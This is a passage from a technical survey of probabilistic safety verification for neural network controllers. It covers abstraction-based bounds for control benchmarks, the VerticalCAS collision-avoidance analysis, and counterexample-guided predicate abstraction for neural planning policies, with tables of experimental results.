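| Car, 7 steps | Boxes | 0.33 | no | 11,334 | 176 min | 0.040 |
| Car, 7 steps | Octagons | 0.33 | no | 7,609 | 152 min | 0.031 |
| Car, 7 steps | Adjusted slopes | 0.33 | yes | 2,440 | 70 min | 0.47 |
| Car, 7 steps | Adjusted slopes | 0.33 | no | 6,710 | 113 min | 0.038 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Boxes | 0.5 | no | 5,436 | 69 min | 0.057 |

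If all these bounds are sound, the car's real failure probability is at most 0.031, so the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high. Someone who had run only the analysis that gave 0.62 would probably have rejected a fairly safe controller. For the ball, the analysis with boxes and reuse gave 0.63, while octagons gave 0.0 in about the same time.

Bacci traces the worst results to a few very large regions that had absorbed many smaller ones. When such a region touched an unsafe state, its high upper bound on the probability of failure spread to every region with a transition into it. The program had not split these large regions because the network's action probabilities hardly varied inside them. But a network can behave uniformly across a region in which some states are safe and others are certain to fail. Bacci suggests also splitting regions where the upper and lower bounds on the probability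 of failure are far apart.

The adjusted slopes looked very good on the single patch but were disappointing here. Without reuse, they were the fastest of the three shapes, but their bound was no better than the octagons'. With reuse, their larger regions made swallowing worse. On the pendulum, the program couldn't complete seven steps within three hours, even with boxes, so the new method didn't get as far as MOSAIC. The solver is much slower than the quick bounds that MOSAIC uses.

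### Why longer horizons are harder

The wrapping effect makes regions grow from step to step, and the network behaves in more different ways across a larger region. This widens the probability intervals, so the program has to make more cuts or accept looser bounds.

The gap between the bounds would grow even if the regions stayed the same size. Suppose the probability of failing in any one step lies between 0.01 and 0.03. The probability of failing within seven steps then lies between 0.07 and 0.19, and within 20 steps between 0.18 and 0.46. Bacci argues that limiting the interval width to φ at each step limits it to φᵏ for a path of k steps, so the uncertainty would shrink. That is wrong. If each of two steps has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, the path has a probability between 0.64 and 0.81, so the width grows from 0.1 to 0.17.

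Methods without probabilities have the same problem. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) write in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that analyses that propagate sets of states through a network and its environment give more conservative results as the horizon grows. They consider checks of a single decision the most mature tools in the field, but such checks cannot show what happens over time.

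### Training the network on regions

Most of the work so far goes into finding out what a network does across a region. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid this work by changing the network's input. They divide the state space into finitely many "decision units" and train the network on the units instead of exact states. All states in a unit then have the same action probabilities, so running the network once per unit gives them. The method needs no solver or bounds on softmax, and it works for a network of any design.

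The idea goes back to *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), which used the same division into cells for training and for verification. This removes the midpoint problem for the network, because the real controller also receives only the cell as input. The system's motion still causes some error, because the states in one cell usually move to a region that overlaps several cells, and the model has to allow all of them. A region that straddles one boundary in each of three dimensions overlaps eight cells.

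Yang and colleagues turn the result into an ordinary MDP and reuse abstract states to keep it small. They report that their method gives tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, with less computation. However, it can't verify a network already trained on exact states. The network in their method also can't distinguish between states in the same unit, so large units may make it a worse controller.

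### Seven dimensions, but no neural controller

The examples so far have at most four variables. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, reached seven by storing interval MDPs more compactly. An ordinary interval MDP may need a lower and an upper probability for every pair of cells. But if random noise affects each variable independently, the probability of landing in a cell is a product with one factor per variable. On a grid with four columns and five rows, it is then enough to store nine intervals for each starting cell, one per column and one per row, instead of 20.

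For a system with seven variables and 8⁷ (about 2.1 million) cells, this reduced the memory from an estimated 70 terabytes to 2.3 gigabytes. The computation took just under four hours. Averaged over the starting cells, the probability that the system stays safe for ten steps is guaranteed to be at least 0.952.

This system has no neural network or controller. Like the six-variable system in the same study, it is linear and has no inputs. The study does include a cartpole with a neural network, but that network predicts how the cart and pole move, and the method computes its own policy. With 192,000 cells, the analysis took about 13 minutes, whereas just building an ordinary interval MDP took almost 12 hours. But the bounds were nearly useless, because the guaranteed probability of staying safe averaged 0.004 and the upper bound was on average 0.76 higher than the lower one.

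Keeping the factors separate also tightens the bounds. Suppose the next cell is in the top row with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and in the left column with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The system fails if it lands in the top left or bottom right cell. If we multiply the intervals, the top left cell gets at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the bottom right at most 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The other two cells have a combined probability of at least 0.38, so the adversary can raise the failure probability to 0.62. But the highest failure probability that any single pair of row and column probabilities can produce is 0.5.

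Finding this exact maximum is hard in general because it involves products of unknown probabilities. Mathiesen and colleagues optimise one variable at a time, which gives 0.54 or 0.6 here, depending on the order. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) instead bounds each product with linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes, which rule out many of the impossible distributions. Here the envelopes give exactly 0.5.

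A randomising controller doesn't fit the simple product form, because its choice of action can affect several variables at once. Mathiesen and colleagues also handle mixtures, in which a random draw first selects one of several product distributions, with selection probabilities known only to lie within intervals. A randomising network could take this form, with one product distribution per action and the softmax intervals bounding the action probabilities. But they tested the mixture version only on a two-variable system that switches at random between linear motions, again without a controller.

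## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: bounding the policy cell by cell

The analyses of poles, cars and bouncing balls covered at most 20 steps. VerticalCAS, which advised the two pilots in the game, starts up to 40 one-second steps before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounded the probability of a near mid-air collision over all 40 steps, for every starting altitude and vertical speed in the system's range.

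The nine networks are smaller than the ones in the game, with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs each, but they take the same four inputs. The relative altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) ranges from 8,000 feet below to 8,000 feet above, and both vertical speeds range up to 100 feet per second in either direction.

### Pilots without goals

In the game, each pilot chose an acceleration. Here both aircraft accelerate at random with fixed odds. The intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, accelerates downwards at g/8 or keeps its vertical speed, each with probability 1/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 32 feet per second squared). The odds for the pilot who receives the advice depend on the previous advisory:

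| Previous advisory | Pilot's acceleration |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | none (0.34), g/3 down (0.33) or g/3 up (0.33) |
| Do not climb, or descend | g/3 down (0.5), g/2 down (0.3) or g/3 up (0.2) |
| Strengthen descent | g/2.5 down (0.5), g/2 down (0.3) or g/3 up (0.2) |

The probabilities for climbing advisories are the same, with the directions reversed. The pilot acts on the advisory from one second earlier, and one time in five responds in the wrong direction. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so there are nine possible outcomes per second. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when the countdown reaches zero.

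### Which advisories are possible in a cell

The program first divides the input space into cells and finds out which advisories the network can give in each one:

1. Start with one cell that covers the whole input space.
2. Run the network on the corners of the cell. If they produce different advisories, split the cell along the dimensions in which neighbouring corners disagree.
3. If all corners agree, use Reluval, a program for verifying neural networks, to find every advisory that the network can give anywhere in the cell.
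4. If there is more than one, split the cell. Continue until each cell has a single advisory or has reached a minimum size.

Testing corners is a form of sampling, but it can't make the result unsound, because the program uses it only to decide on splits. Even when the corners agree, the middle of the cell may differ, so Reluval still has to check the whole cell.

For all four inputs, this took 656 seconds on one processor. Splitting every dimension each time took 2,500 seconds, and Katz and colleagues estimate that a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have taken 16,000 seconds. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had used a fixed grid designed by hand, with smaller cells at similar altitudes. Its 653,600 cells required more than 52 million runs of Reluval, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. Those networks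 had only three inputs, because the intruder always flew level.

Adaptive splitting has since become a standard technique. MathWorks describes a version for testing whether the output of similar networks is stable. In its example, dividing every input into eight equal parts left 82% of the cells with inconclusive verification results.

### The worst advisory and the worst cell

For a fixed policy π on discrete states, the failure probability x follows the ordinary recursion

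x(s) = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′)

where x is 1 for unsafe states. Katz and colleagues replace it with a recursion on cells:

x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · [ max over c′ in Cᵢ(c, a) of x(c′) ]

Here A(c) is the set of advisories the network can give in cell c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ(c, a) is the set of cells the aircraft might reach after advisory a and outcome i. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe region counts as unsafe. The outer maximum takes the worst advisory, and the inner one takes the worst next cell for each outcome. If every cell contained only one state, there would be one possible advisory, and one next cell for each outcome, so the formula would reduce to the ordinary recursion.

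The equations of motion determine which cells can be reached next. Suppose that in some cell the intruder is 500 to 600 feet above the pilot's aircraft and descending at 80 to 90 feet per second, while the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 0 to 10 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 and the intruder does not accelerate, the intruder is about 395 to 515 feet above one second later. With cells 100 feet tall, this range overlaps three cells, and the program assigns the full probability of the outcome to the cell with the highest bound.

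This step uses no interpolation or sampling. Interpolation would have weakened the guarantee, because it averages the values at neighbouring points. If the real probability jumps from 0 to 0.1 halfway between two grid points, interpolation gives only about 0.05 just past the jump. Taking the maximum cannot underestimate in this way, but it requires a finite number of outcomes, so each aircraft has only three possible accelerations.

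A simplified case with two outcomes shows both maxima at work. The previous advisory was to climb, and the pilot accelerates upwards with probability 0.8 and downwards with probability 0.2. The network can now give two different advisories in the cell. The table lists the bounds of the cells where the aircraft might land:

| New advisory | Pilot accelerates up (0.8) | Pilot accelerates down (0.2) | Bound |
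|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.01 or 0.02 | 0.05 or 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036 |
| Do not climb | 0.03 or 0.04 | 0.10 or 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.092 |

The new advisory does not affect how the aircraft moves during this second, but it affects the pilot's next response, so the two rows have different bounds. The bound for the whole cell is 0.092. If the network advises climbing almost everywhere in the cell, and most states end up in the better cells, the typical probability is closer to 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.018.

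### Splitting cells while solving

Katz and colleagues first tried the method on a smaller problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The cells from the first stage gave a bound of 1 on the probability of a near mid-air collision.

The first stage makes cells small only where the network's advice changes. Cells elsewhere can be very large, which causes the same problem as the single large cell on the road to the wall. If an aircraft climbs 25 feet per second in a cell 500 feet tall, the model can put it back at the dangerous end every second, so the climb never helps.

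The program therefore also splits cells during value iteration, using the bounds it has computed so far. For each outcome, it compares the highest and lowest bounds among the possible landing cells. In the example above, the largest difference is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If this exceeds a threshold, the program splits the cell so that each part has fewer possible landing cells. It can also compare the advisories, whose bounds differ by 0.092 − 0.036 = 0.056, and split the cell if that difference is too large. Reluval then checks the new cells.

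These were the results on the smaller problem, using five processor cores:

| When the program splits a cell | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the advice changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also if landing cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also if landing cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also if landing cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
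| As in the previous row, and if advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

All five bounds are valid for the same network, so the first one was at least 37 times too high. The thresholds only determine where the program adds cells. Most of the new cells lie in a narrow band that slopes upwards from the collision region, because an intruder descending this fast is most dangerous when it is well above the other aircraft. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as the final grid.

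The comparison between advisories quadrupled the running time but lowered the bound by only 12%. The first stage had already put small cells along the boundaries between advisories, which probably left little room for improvement there.

This approach reaches 40 steps because all encounters share one set of cells, whereas MOSAIC creates new boxes at every step. However, the cells have to cover the whole input space, including situations that would never arise with the network in control.

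### Comparing the table, the simulations and the bound

The full problem, in which the intruder's speed also varies, took about ten days on nine processor cores. If both aircraft start in level flight with 40 seconds left and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0473. The bound is 0.0462 if the advised aircraft starts out climbing at 60 feet per second, and 0.0437 if both aircraft do.

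Over all starting states with 40 seconds left, the highest bound is 0.0605. In that cell, the intruder is about 660 feet below the advised aircraft and descending at 78 feet per second, while the advised aircraft descends toward it at almost 100 feet per second. The cell is at the edge of the model's speed range, and one more second of downward acceleration takes the advised aircraft out of that range. The bound therefore depends on how the model treats aircraft that leave the range.

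Katz and colleagues compared their bounds with two other estimates, based on the same model of the pilot and the intruder:

| Estimate | Policy | Method | Upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | The table that the networks were trained to imitate | Model checking, with interpolation between table entries | No |
| Simulation | The networks | 1,000 random runs from each of various starting states | No |
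| Cells | The networks | Worst advisory and worst landing cell | Yes |

For the level-flight case, the bound was at least as high as both other estimates at every point of the countdown, and it stayed close to them. The simulations are evidence that the bound is not very loose, but they can't replace it. 1,000 runs give only a rough estimate. If the real probability is 0.03, the simulated frequency will often be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.04. The simulations also cover only selected starting states.

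The values for the networks were slightly higher than those for the table. Replacing the table with networks did not necessarily make the system more dangerous, because the bound may be higher than the networks' real probability. Early on, the analysis also exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the policy.

### What the pilot model leaves out

Katz and colleagues describe their pilot model as conservative, but it makes sustained errors rare. The simulated pilot accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2 each second, which seems unusually often. However, the model draws each second's response independently of the last, so the probability of five wrong responses in a row is only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

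Real errors can last much longer. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS, which large airliners must currently carry, assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It also describes the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instructions instead of the conflicting TCAS advisory. The bound of 0.0605 does not apply to a pilot who keeps acting against the advisory.

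Longer delays can be a particular problem for this kind of network. Julian and Kochenderfer found that a three-second delay made near mid-air collisions possible in their over-approximation. While the pilot was still following an old advisory to climb, the aircraft could pass through the intruder's altitude, and the network would then reverse its advice repeatedly. Allowing only one reversal solved the problem.

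The intruder in the probabilistic model also draws a new acceleration every second, so it rarely accelerates towards the other aircraft for long. It does not react to the other aircraft and has no collision-avoidance system of its own. The model gives the networks exact altitudes and speeds, whereas real sensor readings contain errors.

Even within the model, 0.0605 applies only to an encounter that has already begun, from the worst starting cell, and is not the risk per flight. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues put the probability that a near mid-air collision is an actual collision at below 0.1. They also say that aviation authorities judge such systems by their risk ratio, which compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system. Calculating this ratio requires knowing how often each type of encounter occurs.

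The bound also doesn't apply to any certified system. VerticalCAS is an open-source imitation of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The version of ACAS X for large aircraft is an international standard and uses a lookup table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had already studied probabilistic verification for ACAS X itself in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Neural networks could shrink the table by a factor of about 1,000, but according to the 2025 survey, certifying systems that use them will likely require new regulatory processes.

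### Possible collisions and probable ones

Other researchers have asked only whether a collision is possible. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their level-flying intruder cannot cause one, even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the proof failed at 6. Such an analysis would be of little use with the pilot model of Katz, Julian and colleagues, because a pilot who may accelerate in the wrong direction every second can always cause a collision eventually.

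A low probability can hide systematic mistakes, though. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked somewhat larger VerticalCAS networks against a set of advisories already proven safe for an unlimited time. They left out "clear of conflict" advisories and assumed that the intruder flies level. Two of the eight networks passed, and the other six gave unsafe advice in thousands of regions. One network told the pilot to climb, then reversed its advice and caused a near mid-air collision six seconds later. An engineer can use a list of these regions to retrain the network, but cannot tell from a probability bound of 0.05 whether the remaining risk comes from bad advice or chance.

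However, a list of unsafe regions doesn't show how often an aircraft enters them. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a simplified game with a hostile intruder. Of 185,000 critical cells, where the choice of action decides whether the aircraft can still be sure of escaping, they could prove the network safe in only 21,400. Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell. The recursion of Katz, Julian and colleagues accounts for this, because an unsafe cell raises a starting state's bound only in proportion to the probability of reaching it, as precisely as the cells allow.

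### Adding more inputs

The recursion is general, but the evidence for it comes from one problem with four continuous inputs and nine advisories. Even there, the cell with the highest bound is only about 8 feet tall and 0.8 feet per second wide in each speed. A uniform grid of cells this size would need 134 million cells for each combination of countdown second and previous advisory, or about 50 billion in total. Adaptive splitting avoids most of them only because the network gives the same advice across large regions and most of the space is far from danger.

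Horizontal manoeuvres are harder because the direction to the intruder, its heading and both speeds matter. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories for a horizontal system, even with both speeds fixed. Dividing each speed into ten ranges would raise the number of cells to 7.4 billion.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, used a different method to let the speeds vary. They rounded the aircraft's state before passing it to the networks and searched backwards from collisions, without computing probabilities. Their search found collisions that also occur with the original networks, even though the pilot obeyed at once and the intruder flew straight.

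Katz, Julian and colleagues say that their method will not scale to inputs such as camera images. Even the corner test becomes impractical with so many inputs, because a cell with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. ReluVal and similar programs also work best on small ReLU networks.

A list of possible advisories is enough here because each network always gives the advisory with the highest score. For a network that chooses at random, the model must also include the probability intervals of *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a controller outputs a steering angle, the program cannot list its possible actions and would have to work with ranges of angles, which would loosen the bound further.

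## Planning problems: refining the abstraction from failed counterexamples

Katz, Julian and colleagues split a cell of the aircraft model wherever the bounds around it differed too much, even if no encounter was likely to reach that cell. A program can split cells more selectively by checking how the abstraction reaches a failure. If the real system could not fail that way, the program splits the states that made the failure look possible. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this idea to neural networks that solve planning problems. Their queries set no limit on the number of steps, whereas the analyses of poles, cars and aircraft stopped after 6 to 40 steps.

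The experiments use three test problems. In Blocksworld, the network stacks blocks, some of which accidentally drop onto the table, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. In Puzzle, it slides eight tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, and a tile may slip into a forbidden position. In Transport, a truck delivers packages along a straight road. It may drop a package whenever it loads more than one, and dropping one counts as a failure.

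All variables are whole numbers within fixed ranges, so the number of states is finite. An action can have several possible effects with unknown probabilities, and the method then assumes the worst case. The method looks for the highest failure probability over all permitted starting states.

### Grouping states by conditions

Predicate abstraction puts two states in the same group if they satisfy exactly the same linear conditions, called predicates, such as x + y ≤ 1. With n predicates, there can be up to 2ⁿ groups.

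An action leads from group A to groups B₁, B₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … if at least one real state s meets all of these requirements:

- s is in A, and the action is possible in s.
- The network chooses the action in s.
- For every i, the outcome with probability pᵢ leads from s to a state in Bᵢ.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) gives an example with two variables, x and y, that range from 0 to 5. States are grouped only by whether x ≥ y, and an action lowers x by 1 if x ≥ y. From x = y = 1, the action leads to x = 0 and y = 1, so there is a transition from the group "x ≥ y" to the group "x < y". If a network chooses this action only when x ≥ y + 2, no state in the first group leads to the second, and the transition disappears.

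Every real move under the network has a matching transition in the abstraction, so the abstraction's maximum failure probability is an upper bound on the real failure probability, as in the example of the road to the wall.

To find the transitions, the program uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. Each ReLU in the network adds an either-or condition, and the general solver Z3 was far too slow on its own, so the program mainly uses Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. Marabou allows whole-number variables to take fractional values, so it may return x = 2.5. In that case the program runs Marabou twice more, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

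Each of these searches covers a single decision and contains one copy of the network. The encoding by Akintunde and co-authors needs a copy for every step. Vinzent and colleagues built a similar encoding for comparison in 2022. For networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer, it checked at most four steps of any Blocksworld, Puzzle or Transport problem in 12 hours.

At that time, they still chose the conditions by hand. Too few conditions made the groups large and the searches slow, and too many made the number of groups explode. An intermediate set worked best for Blocksworld and Puzzle, where each block or tile has a counter for its moving cost that rises whenever a move fails. This set distinguished everything except the counters' values.

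### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement finds suitable conditions automatically. In a setting without probabilities, a counterexample is a single path from a starting state to a failure. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann developed the method for neural networks in this setting.

With probabilities, one path is rarely enough. If the permitted failure probability is 0.3 and each path to a failure has probability 0.1, a counterexample needs at least four paths. Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, in *Probabilistic CEGAR*, had worked out how to collect and test such sets of paths for systems without neural networks. The 2026 method combines the two:

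1. Start with a single condition, which is true in the unsafe states and false elsewhere.
2. Find the starting group and the adversary that give the highest failure probability in the abstraction. If this is within the limit, report "safe".
3. Otherwise, list the paths by which this adversary causes a failure, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the limit.
4. Check whether the real system, with the network in control, could follow these paths from a single starting state. If so, report "unsafe".
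5. If not, add conditions that separate the states responsible for the false counterexample, and go back to step 2.

If the abstraction contains a loop, infinitely many paths may lead to a failure. But when their total probability exceeds the limit, finitely many of them are enough to exceed it, so step 3 always ends.

### Why a counterexample can be false

Suppose a truck sets out with one to six packages. Because of road works, it has to cross a bridge with probability 0.5 and a windy ridge with probability 0.5. The bridge collapses under a truck carrying four or more packages, and the wind overturns a truck carrying two or fewer. The network always drives on. The permitted failure probability is 0.6.

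At first, the conditions describe only where the truck is. The group "on the bridge" includes trucks with every possible load, so the adversary can pick one with five packages, and the bridge collapses. On the ridge, the adversary can pick a truck with one package, which blows over. Each of these two paths has probability 0.5 and ends in failure, so the abstraction's failure probability is 1.

Each path is real: a truck that starts with five packages can follow the first, and a truck that starts with one can follow the second. But no truck is in danger on both roads. The real failure probability is 0.5 for most loads and 0 for a load of three, so the counterexample is false.

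To detect this, the program computes

max over starting states s of Σ Pr(σ) · [σ is possible from s]

where the sum runs over the collected paths σ, and the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Here the result is 0.5. The program also has to allow for paths it has not collected. If their total probability in the abstraction is 0.05, the failure probability cannot exceed 0.55 and the counterexample is false. If it is 0.2, the program has to collect more paths before it can decide.

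A counterexample can fail because one path is impossible or because the paths share no starting state. In both cases, the reason may lie in the system or in the network. Variations on the truck example show all four combinations:

| | Caused by the system | Caused by the network |
|---|---|---|
| One path is impossible | The truck always leaves up to three packages at a depot before the bridge, so it never has four on the bridge. | The network turns back just before the bridge if the truck has four or more packages. |
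| The paths share no starting state | The bridge is dangerous only with four or more packages, and the ridge only with two or fewer. | Both roads are dangerous with three packages, but the network turns back just before the ridge with exactly that load. |

### Which conditions to add

If the system cannot follow a path, the program works backwards along it. In the depot example, a truck can have four packages on the bridge only if it had at least seven before the depot. The program adds the conditions "load ≥ 4" and "load ≥ 7". No truck sets out with seven packages, so the path disappears.

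If the network makes a path impossible, the program compares two states that the abstraction has grouped together. Suppose the network makes the truck turn back before the bridge with five packages but drive onto it with two. The abstraction has let a truck with two packages drive onto the bridge and then treated it as a truck with five. The program adds the condition "load > 2" to separate the two loads. This is only an approximation, because the network's choice changes between three and four packages. In the next round, the program may compare loads of five and three and add "load > 3", which removes the path.

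This technique is called witness splitting. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues compared it with a simpler one that separates the single state where the network disagrees from all other states. The simpler technique was faster on 11 of the easier problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems overall.

If the paths share no starting state, the program compares starting states. For the bridge and the ridge, it might pick a truck with one package and a truck with five, and add the condition "load ≤ 1". Trucks with two to six packages are still in one group, which can fail on both roads, so the next round may add "load ≤ 2". After that, no group can fail on both roads. The bound falls from 1 to 0.5, which is within the limit, and the program reports "safe".

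The program checks the system before the network, because searches that involve the network take much longer. Without using the network, it picks one set of paths that is probable enough, then checks whether the network can follow all of them from a common starting state. If not, it adds conditions, even though another set might have passed. This can delay an "unsafe" verdict but can't produce a wrong one. Ideally, the program would find the starting state from which the network can follow the most probable set of paths, but few solvers can handle this maximisation with a neural network in it.

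### What the theorems guarantee

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the analysis of each counterexample ends, and that the policy is unsafe whenever the analysis accepts one. They also prove that the whole loop ends with a correct verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe". MOSAIC computes only upper bounds, so it could not prove a controller unsafe.

The loop ends because every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group, and the number of states is finite. In the worst case, it continues until every state is in its own group, which is the enumeration the method is supposed to avoid. The theorems therefore do not guarantee an answer within a useful time.

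A network may also be judged "safe" only because it soon gets stuck. If it picks an action that is impossible in the current state, the run ends without counting as a failure, which can keep the failure probability low. A common remedy is an applicability filter, which restricts the network to possible actions. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) reports that the filter's extra constraints make verification harder. The solver has to consider which other actions are possible as well as how the network scores them.

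### Half of the instances finished

The 2026 experiment covered 32 combinations of problem and network, with and without the filter. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 ReLUs, and each run could use up to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The program narrowed an interval around the worst-case failure probability instead of checking one fixed limit. The lower bound came from paths it had confirmed as real, and the upper bound came from the abstraction. The program stopped when the bounds were at most 0.05 apart.

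The program finished on 16 of the 32 instances. The table shows a selection in which the networks ignore moving costs. The numbers of paths come from an earlier workshop version, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, which reports the same bounds and times:

| Problem | Neurons per hidden layer | Filter | Bounds | Time | Most paths collected |
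|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | no | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 s | 75 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | no | [0.25, 0.27] | 33 s | 20 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | [0.17, 0.19] | 7,553 s | 5 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | yes | [0.19, 1] | unfinished | 179,662 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | [0.27, 0.30] | 14,227 s | 258 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | [0.95, 1] | 31,376 s | 29 |
| Puzzle | 64 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 9,630 s | 209,271 |
| Puzzle | 32 | no | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 2 |
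| Transport | 16 | no | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 2 |

Ten of the 16 finished runs ended with a lower bound of at least 0.95. These are clear results, but they only identify very bad policies. Showing that a policy is reasonably safe requires a low upper bound, and the published upper bound is below 1 on only nine of the 32 instances, eight with four blocks and one with six.

The interval was [0.1, 1] for all four Transport instances and six of the eight Puzzle instances. The lower bound proves that the policy fails at least one time in ten from some starting state, but the analysis cannot distinguish a policy that fails one time in ten from one that always fails.

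With the filter, 9 of 13 runs did not finish, compared with 7 of 19 without it. The unfinished runs spent their time on different steps. On the unfinished Puzzle instances, the program spent almost no time on counterexamples, so building and searching the abstraction must have taken nearly all of it. In the four-block example with the filter, it spent almost the whole 12 hours analysing counterexamples. The filter tends to produce many unlikely paths, and the program has to collect many of them to exceed the limit. Probabilities cause most of this extra work in analysing counterexamples, but they add little to the time for building an abstraction because each action has only a few random outcomes.

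The program can also check a single limit directly instead of narrowing an interval, which is sometimes faster. For one cost-aware network with four blocks, confirming a limit of 0.5 took 399 seconds directly and 1,145 seconds by narrowing. With the filter, the direct check did not finish, but the narrowing method confirmed the same limit after 2,056 seconds. The narrowing method starts with a limit of 0 and keeps the conditions it finds as the limit rises, which probably led it to a better abstraction.

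### Giving the network to ordinary model checkers

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. None accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers rewrote each network as an automaton, a small model with its own variables and steps. Before each move, this automaton computes the values of the neurons and then permits only the action the network selects.

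Modest and ePMC allow variables with real values, so the translation was straightforward. For Storm, PRISM and PET, Vinzent and colleagues had to round the neurons' values and store them as whole numbers. Rounding can change the policy. If two actions score 0.504 and 0.496, both become 0.50 when rounded to two decimal places, and the encoded network may choose the wrong one. A result from these three tools therefore might not apply to the original network. They used the encoding only to compare running times.

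They tried several ways of solving the resulting models:

| Tool | Methods tried |
|---|---|
| ePMC | Build all states, then run value iteration |
| PET | Explore only part of the state space |
| Modest | List states explicitly; heuristic search for the maximum probability |
| PRISM | List states explicitly; decision diagrams; combinations of the two |
| Storm | The same three as PRISM; abstraction refinement with predicates |

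Every configuration ran out of time or memory on every instance, except that Storm's explicit engine solved one six-block problem with no filter. The network in that instance ignores costs and has 16 neurons per hidden layer. Storm took 180 seconds, while the new program took less than 80.

The policy in that instance fails with probability at least 0.95, and the new program needed at most 29 paths to show it. Storm may have succeeded because most runs fail quickly, which leaves few states to explore. That can't be the whole explanation, because Storm did not succeed on other policies whose failures also took only 29 paths to establish.

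### Too many states or an unsuitable encoding?

The general-purpose tools may have failed because the planning problems have too many states to list, or because the tools cannot handle a network written as an automaton. The 2026 comparison does not separate these causes, because none of the tools ran the network directly while listing states, the way COOL-MC does.

The 2022 study includes a test of this kind on versions of the problems without probabilities. Vinzent and colleagues wrote a program that ran the network directly, without encoding its decisions, from every starting state and listed all the states it could reach. The program succeeded within a second on Racetrack, a small driving problem, but ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on Puzzle, Transport, and Blocksworld with six and eight blocks. Removing the encoding would therefore probably not have been enough to solve these problems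 within the same memory.

Enumeration might still be possible for Transport with more than 4 gigabytes of memory and a faster program. The 2022 version has ten locations and 15 interchangeable packages, each at a location or on the truck. There are 3.3 million ways to distribute the packages and ten positions for the truck, which gives about 33 million states. According to PRISM's documentation, models of that size are feasible on a typical PC. Four gigabytes provides only about 120 bytes per state, and the transitions must also fit in that space. At COOL-MC's speed of about 3 milliseconds per state, running the network on every state would take 27 hours.

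There is also strong evidence against the encoding. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues gave encoded networks to nuXmv, a model checker for systems without probabilities. They tried several of its methods that reason about sets of states with logical formulas instead of listing each state, including two that used predicate abstraction with refinement. Within 12 hours per run, nuXmv proved no policy safe, while the specialised program proved 14 of 27 safe, one in under nine seconds. The number of states can't explain this difference, because these nuXmv methods don't list them. The specialised program had a solver built for neural networks and examined one decision at a time, whereas nuXmv is not designed for constraints with an either-or condition for every neuron.

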